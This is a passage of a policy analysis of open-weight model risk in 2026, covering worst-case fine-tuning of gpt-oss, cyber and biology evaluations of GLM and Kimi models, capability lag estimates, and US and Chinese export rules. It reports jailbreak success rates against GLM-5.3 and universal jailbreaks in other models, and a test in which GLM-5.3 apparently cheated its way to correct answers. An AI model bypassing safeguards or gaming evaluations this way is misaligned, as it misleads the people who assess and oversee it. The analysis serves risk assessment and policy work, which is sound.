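OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer before publishing the weights. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach OpenAI's High level in cyber security, or in biology and chemistry? And would publication significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models as a group?

OpenAI tested this by training the model as an attacker might. For biology, its researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. The model could browse the web while it worked. For cyber security, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find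 a hidden piece of text.

The altered model stayed below the High level and did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compared it with other open models and concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from them, but would not substantially advance those capabilities. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well.

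OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match, so in August 2025 the result was probably close to the worst that anyone else could have achieved. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the study measured only task scores, which can't show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory or during a real break-in.

If evaluators fine-tune a new model for harm but compare it with open rivals they haven't altered, they exaggerate the risk it adds, since an attacker could fine-tune the rivals too.

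The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) bases its cyber rating on a similar comparison. Beam's developer rates the risk as Limited if the model does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". A Critical rating requires that the model make a decisive contribution to severe harm that neither a released open model nor a frontier model without robust safeguards could have made. Beam's results were in line with those of comparable open models. As with any marginal-risk test, the baseline rises with each stronger release, and 2026 had several.

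### The open models of 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, both overall and in cyber security, though well behind the best closed American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
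| CTF Archive: difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: a private programming test | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified: a public programming test | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |

Open models seem to have caught up more in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Defenders do much of this work. The companies used different tests from CAISI's, so the comparison only suggests this difference.

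GLM-5.2 was also better at short tasks than at whole attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it strongest on bounded technical problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

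Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 that summer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, K3 was the best open model so far at offensive cyber work but still far behind the American leaders. Z.ai considered the later GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the delay gave both sides of the debate over open weights an argument. Z.ai had admitted that the model was dangerous enough to need extra care, and had then published it anyway under a permissive licence.

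In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners in April because it could build complete attacks on its own. They write that open models with this ability "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and the two models could share this ability without being equally good at it. CAISI's assessment, which the paper quotes, did rank GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model.

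A high score can also credit a model with a skill it doesn't have if evaluators don't check how it reached its answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which the model succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

The conclusion that gpt-oss was safe enough to publish may still be right, but it can't be applied to models like these. Its comparison with o3 is no longer a useful test, because the best open models have long since surpassed the hosted models of mid-2025.

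### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI published a similar estimate for cyber security in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, from exercises for technical novices to problems for specialists with over ten years' experience, and looked for the earlier closed model with the closest results.

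| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models small enough for consumer hardware, general ability | A year or less |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
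| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

AISI had earlier measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes the later figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. This doesn't prove that the gap widened again, because Epoch and AISI use different tests, but it fits a warning AISI gave in July. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them as quickly. If Epoch counts from GLM-5.3's release in August, its figure also suggests that the model had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview, which was then about four months old.

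Most of these estimates of the gap could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Similarly, CAISI's scores put GLM-5.2 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and 36 points behind on the private one. This may be because developers train on material that resembles public tests, though the private test may simply be harder. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, which would make its estimate of the gap slightly too high.

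People draw opposite conclusions from the lag. If it is five months, a supporter of open release can argue that restricting the best hosted models delays misuse by only that long, which is too little to justify cutting off everyone who would use them well. A supporter of restriction can argue that governments have to act immediately, because anyone will be able to get what companies now reserve for vetted users in five months, without safeguards.

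The five-month lag can't settle this, because each side makes a different assumption about whether a rule would reach the developers of open models. If it does, it can lengthen the lag, which is five months under current policy. If it doesn't, the restriction only gives defenders "preparation time", AISI's name for the adaptation buffer described earlier.

The risk a single open release adds depends on how soon another open model of the same quality would have appeared without it. The lag doesn't measure this either, because it shows how soon open models match closed ones. In the summer of 2026, the wait for another such model was a matter of weeks: GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, the weights of Kimi K3 were due at the end of July, and those of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers would have waited about six weeks for a stronger open model.

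On that evidence, each of the three releases added little time by itself, but together they added more. If none of them had been released, the best open model might have been DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI found it comparable to a closed model from November 2025 on separate tasks, but considerably weaker on simulated attacks. The accumulation problem described earlier arose here in less than three months.

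### Price and refusals

Capability scores leave out two things that matter to an attacker. One is price. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who can try repeatedly cares about the cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If, hypothetically, the more expensive model succeeded 20% of the time and the cheaper one 12%, a success would cost $425 with the first and about $383 with the second. A weaker model can therefore add risk because it is cheap, though not on tasks it can never complete. Low prices help defenders with small budgets in the same way.

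The added risk also depends on whether a model will carry out a harmful request. To compare capabilities fairly, CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. Customers can't switch these off, so an attacker may get less help from a stronger hosted model than from a weaker open one.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

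GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests that CAISI sent it with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. These results are consistent with SaferAI's if SaferAI's cyber tasks were more like the exploit tasks, which stated no intention to do harm. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models CAISI tested and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded those answers for detail but not for accuracy, so they don't show that the model knew anything dangerous.

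Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These results matter mainly for Z.ai's hosted version of GLM-5.3 and for unaltered copies.

These comparisons suggest that an open release can add more risk than its capability lag implies, as long as the hosted alternatives are well guarded, but not all of them are. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

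### Novices in a laboratory

All of this evidence comes from tests of models on their own. A model that outscores experts on biology questions may still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or lacks the practical skill to carry out the answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) addressed this with a randomised trial that assigned participants by chance to work with or without language models. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and they were short or had ten participants or fewer.

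In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks relevant to synthetic biology. The researchers registered their plan in advance and fixed the statistical analysis before they learned who had been in which group. Independent judges assessed the results. Access to language models made no significant difference on the main measure.

That is the best public evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate what beginners can do with AI, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. Suppose the groups were equal in size and 10% of the people without AI succeeded. A trial this big would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 28%. It would probably miss a doubling to 20%, which would matter a great deal for a dangerous pathogen.

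The models also date from mid-2025. With a lag of three or four months, open models would have reached that level by about the end of the year, so the result is fairly reassuring about open models of gpt-oss's generation. It is much less informative about the open models of late 2026, or about trained biologists, who may be able to use advice that a novice can't. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

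### Attackers and defenders outside the laboratory

Well-documented misuse of open models mostly involves the sexual images described earlier. Public evidence about their use in cyber and biological attacks comes largely from tests. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that attackers aren't using open models, because developers can't see what people do with downloaded models, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, if any.

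In October 2026, Epoch AI tested something closer to a realistic attack. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the code change can become public before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. The test doesn't show how much open weights added, since a closed model might have been able to do the same. But a closed model's developer could have noticed the misuse and stopped it, and many criminals could afford $1,000. Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

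The best-known defensive use of open models is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. After hosted models refused to help, the company used open models, including GLM-5.2, which was then about a month old. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would carry out tasks that looked like attacks, the same behavior that worried SaferAI.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Epoch's Firefox result supports Papadatos on speed. As an AI company, Hugging Face also has the staff and hardware to run a model that, according to Irregular, has 750 billion weights. Most hospitals would need someone else to run it, and a hosted service with vetted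 access could also do that.

The research benefits of open weights are easier to separate from those of hosted models. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that studies that fine-tune a model for a particular subject or examine its internal workings mostly need the weights. Companies' interfaces usually allow only limited versions of either. Studies that only send prompts and record the answers can often use a hosted model. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also relies on them for some of its safety research.

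If a release is judged by the risk it adds beyond existing models, its benefits should be judged the same way. A researcher studying how language models store facts may do nearly as well with last year's open model as with a new one, but a defender facing an attacker who has GLM-5.3 probably can't rely on an older model. The case for publishing a very capable new model therefore depends heavily on its value for defence. The evidence for that value so far is one prominent success, and there is a lot of disagreement about whether attackers or defenders move faster.

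### How rarely developers check

Few developers do anything as thorough as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes four practices for evaluating open models, because tests designed for closed models overlook some of the risks of publishing weights. The paper reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four practices, and most met none.

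Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. It did more for GLM-5.3, giving security partners two weeks with the model and publishing its scores on two cyber tests. Those scores help outsiders compare the model with competing models, but they don't replace testing a copy fine-tuned for harm.

Government institutes have filled part of the gap, but late. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, three weeks after the weights came out, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after that model's planned release. Neither CAISI nor AISI ran a worst-case test on GLM-5.2. CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

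A marginal-risk rule that lets developers publish unless someone shows an added risk would reward this lack of testing. The developer is the only party certain to have the weights before release, so under such a rule it is better off not testing them. Requiring a worst-case test of any model near the open frontier would remove that advantage and still let the developer publish if the test found little risk. The test should answer both of OpenAI's questions, not only how the model compares with its rivals.

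## Whether national rules can reach models published abroad

A release rule binds only developers within a government's reach, and most of the strongest open models of 2026 come from China. Hedlin names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models handled close to 60% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that thousands of developers use to reach AI models, and that this share had nearly tripled since January.

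If a US law stopped an American company from publishing a model no stronger than these, attackers would lose almost nothing. The law would matter more for the most capable closed models. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, attackers would get a capability that open models might otherwise take four to seven months to reach, by the earlier lag estimates. A domestic rule can preserve that delay but not extend it.

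The rules in California, New York and the proposed FRONTIER Act would not cover the Chinese models even if they applied abroad, because they all set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed that threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the EU's heavier duties would apply. The European Commission can fine a provider or restrict its model, but a fine means little to a developer with no business in Europe. Chinese companies increasingly want foreign customers, which gives the Commission some leverage.

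### What American export controls cover

US export controls cover technology that crosses borders, but they generally exclude published material. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and open weights meet that test. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

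The government's one attempt at a general control on weights kept this exclusion. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, starting at 10²⁶ training operations. It exempted any model whose weights had been published. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

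A second exemption covered closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one. Each stronger open model, released in any country, could therefore have exempted more closed models from the rule. Marginal-risk rules have a similar problem, because their baseline also moves.

The rule could also reach foreign models. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the controls covered the weights of an advanced model trained on US-controlled hardware unless the developer published them. CSIS warned that this would encourage other countries to use open models as an "escape hatch". The incentive was backwards for preventing misuse, because a developer could avoid the licence requirement by giving the weights to everyone.

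Commerce never enforced the Diffusion Rule. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department announced in a May 2025 press release that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS filed a replacement on 16 November 2026, which took effect when the Federal Register published it three days later. The replacement formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights.

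The June order against Anthropic relied on other provisions, so rescinding the old rule doesn't prevent a similar order. But neither the rule nor its rescission gave the government a way to control weights a developer had already published.

### The November rule on rented chips

The replacement applies much earlier, by restricting access to the computing power needed to train a model. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The new rule requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

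"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity, at one data centre or a linked group of them. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of its usual peak, training a model as large as China's largest so far would take

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁷ seconds

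or a little over two years. The threshold therefore leaves room for smaller projects and for fine-tuning, but makes it impractical to train a leading model on rented chips at one site without a licence.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. A data centre that already served such customers above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

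It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to export controls. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. It now maintains that its 2023 rules already barred the practice, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly disbelieves. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

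Even if courts uphold the rule, it can't affect models already trained or chips already inside China. It might also give Chinese developers more reason to publish weights. A developer that can't rent enough chips to serve foreign customers can publish its model and let American or European cloud companies run it instead.

### Control before and after publication

No single government controls every point at which it could slow the spread of a dangerous model.

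| Point of control | Who can act | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Countries that supply chips or rent out computing power | Refuse a licence | Doesn't affect finished models or chips the developer already has |
| Copying from closed models | Companies whose models others distil | Detect and block large-scale collection of answers | Companies may need antitrust protection to cooperate |
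| First publication | The developer's own government | Require tests or a licence | Other governments can only put pressure on it |
| Hosting | Governments where the sites, servers or customers are | Require identity checks, monitoring or removal | Doesn't reach private copies |
| Buying | Public agencies and regulated industries | Insist on models that pass stated tests | Attackers don't take part |

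Only the developer's own government can reliably require a test before the weights are public. Other governments have to act earlier, without knowing what the finished model will do, or later, when copies already exist. For Chinese open models, for example, the US government controls some of the training hardware and much of the hosting, while the Chinese government controls the release.

### The American debate over Chinese models

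In July 2026, US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, according to reports that Anthropic cited. In August, Rogin and Frankel said restrictions were still under active consideration. Most officials agreed that the models were a threat, but they didn't agree on what to do.

Officials worried that Beijing could gain influence over the standards, safety rules and political assumptions in software that hospitals, banks and governments might use for decades. They also worried that people could use the models in attacks. A ban on business use would address the first worry but, as Amodei argued in July, not the second.

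Representative Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley Democrat, told Rogin and Frankel that America had to lead on open models or risk letting China become "the world's AI producer". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls new policies that impede domestic open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to that leadership.

The steps the administration took that summer and autumn did not restrict the use of published weights. Its August testing scheme reportedly exempted open models, and the November rule targeted chips. On 24 September, Hedlin was still arguing against a ban on open models as a step the United States might be tempted to take.

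He proposed subsidising American alternatives instead. The government would set performance and safety criteria and promise to pay developers whose open models met them, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. Federal agencies that need customised models would favour secure American open ones. Leading companies could also sell smaller developers the right to train on their models' answers.

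The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the companies would have to release capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

Such a model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The institute thinks this is possible but admits that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow. It is probably narrowest in cyber security, since an American model that could replace GLM-5.3 for most programmers might well have similar hacking abilities.

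### China's draft export controls

China's government promotes open weights but has begun to worry about their consequences. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes its support partly to a shortage of computing power, which open release helps to offset. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for countries to seize a "historic opportunity" to encourage open source, but also for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

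Ten days earlier, Reuters had reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access, and that the options went as far as barring public release. By August, Cheung and Wang saw a tiered system emerging, in which developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

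A draft followed on 16 October. The ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that met any of three tests:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters (weights)
- a place in the global top 10 on a public ranking of performance, usage, safety, efficiency or similar measures

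Accounts differ on which models China's proposed export controls would cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a category tied to national security. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists models trained on such data separately from those that meet the tests. Many fewer models would need a licence under the Straits Times' reading.

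The tests are also poor measures of danger. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models with 2 trillion parameters or more, including Kimi K3. Z.ai's models are smaller, so GLM-5.3, which CAISI ranked as the most cyber-capable open model, would need a licence only if it appeared on a top-10 list. A weaker model could need one because it was popular. Other entries on the list of controlled technologies address danger more directly, including technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code by itself.

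The draft would not ban open release. According to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an account of the ministry's position in the state newspaper Global Times, the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. Exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences and could go ahead once the company registered them. ChinaTalk points out that the public-domain exclusion gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

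Under the part of the system already in force, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since 16 October. The form covers exports made without a contract, possibly to include open releases. Registration alone doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but officials could use it to learn what the company is about to publish. If Beijing later decided to refuse some releases, it could stop granting the licences automatically. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

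American and Chinese officials have thus arrived at a similar exception for published material, but they differ mainly in how they treat first publication. American export rules let a developer avoid controls by publishing, while China's draft would bring at least some open releases into a licensing system, even if approval is automatic for now.

### Countries that build on other people's models

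Most governments neither produce leading models nor control the chips, and many build on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 language-model projects. It reports that of the 40 that disclose their approach, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open model and 4 did both. A limit on new open releases would therefore affect more than half of those 40, although the figures don't show how many use Chinese models.

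The June order against Anthropic gave these governments a reason to distrust hosted American models too. Lawfare describes three models released within days or weeks of the order as responses to American policy: Z.ai's GLM-5.2; an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, built on Alibaba's Qwen; and a Japanese model that Sakana advertised as free of export-control risk. The developers must have started work well before the order, so it could explain how the models were marketed and perhaps when they were released, but hardly why they were built.

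Chinese open models also carry a risk of dependence. Another article in Lawfare compares them to the telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia, where the country needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that uncritical adoption of Chinese models would give Europe a new dependency. Shivam expects China's draft to create uncertainty for Indian companies about future releases and commercial use. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open release.

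The comparison with telecoms is limited because a telecoms supplier can stop maintaining a network, but a model's developer can't take back weights that a country has already downloaded. The country still depends on the developer for the next model, and on whoever has the hardware and skill to run the current one.

### Competing, setting standards or negotiating

Opponents of unilateral limits argue that restricting American open models would let Chinese models take over the market and make everyone less safe. The market shift is plausible, since businesses that want to run their own models would have fewer alternatives. The safety claim depends on American models being safer and on attackers using them. Hedlin argues that the United States has the talent and computing power to develop better protections, which other countries could then copy. But an attacker would choose the most useful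 model with the fewest obstacles, wherever it came from. Safer American models would mainly help honest users, who would be less exposed to weak safeguards and accidents.

A national standard could still work through hosting and purchasing. Because Chinese weights are public, American cloud companies can sell access to them, and The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its models on Amazon's cloud. A government could require any hosted model above a capability limit to run behind tested classifiers, whatever its origin. It could also refuse to buy models whose developers hadn't run worst-case tests, which would give developers a reason to run them. As with any control on hosting, these rules wouldn't cover private copies.

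A dangerous capability would stay out of open release only if the leading producers all withheld it at the same time. Hedlin thinks the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had frontier open models of its own, because both sides would then be giving something up. Otherwise Beijing could see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple China's industry. He also suggests sharing safety methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. That could begin without a treaty, and data filtering would be a natural technique to start with.

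Some of the conditions for an agreement are better than they were in 2025. China's Commerce Ministry now cites misuse by non-state groups as a reason for control. It says it drew on international practice in writing its draft, which uses the same 10²⁶ computing threshold as American state laws. But a shared threshold at that level would have missed every Chinese model released by October. The two governments would also need common tests of dangerous capability, and CNAS warns that without reliable measurements, some models will be misjudged and then spread worldwide. Each government would have to trust the other's results or let outsiders check them. When Xi visited Washington in September, Hedlin wrote that the question of what to do about open weights had received "surprisingly little attention".
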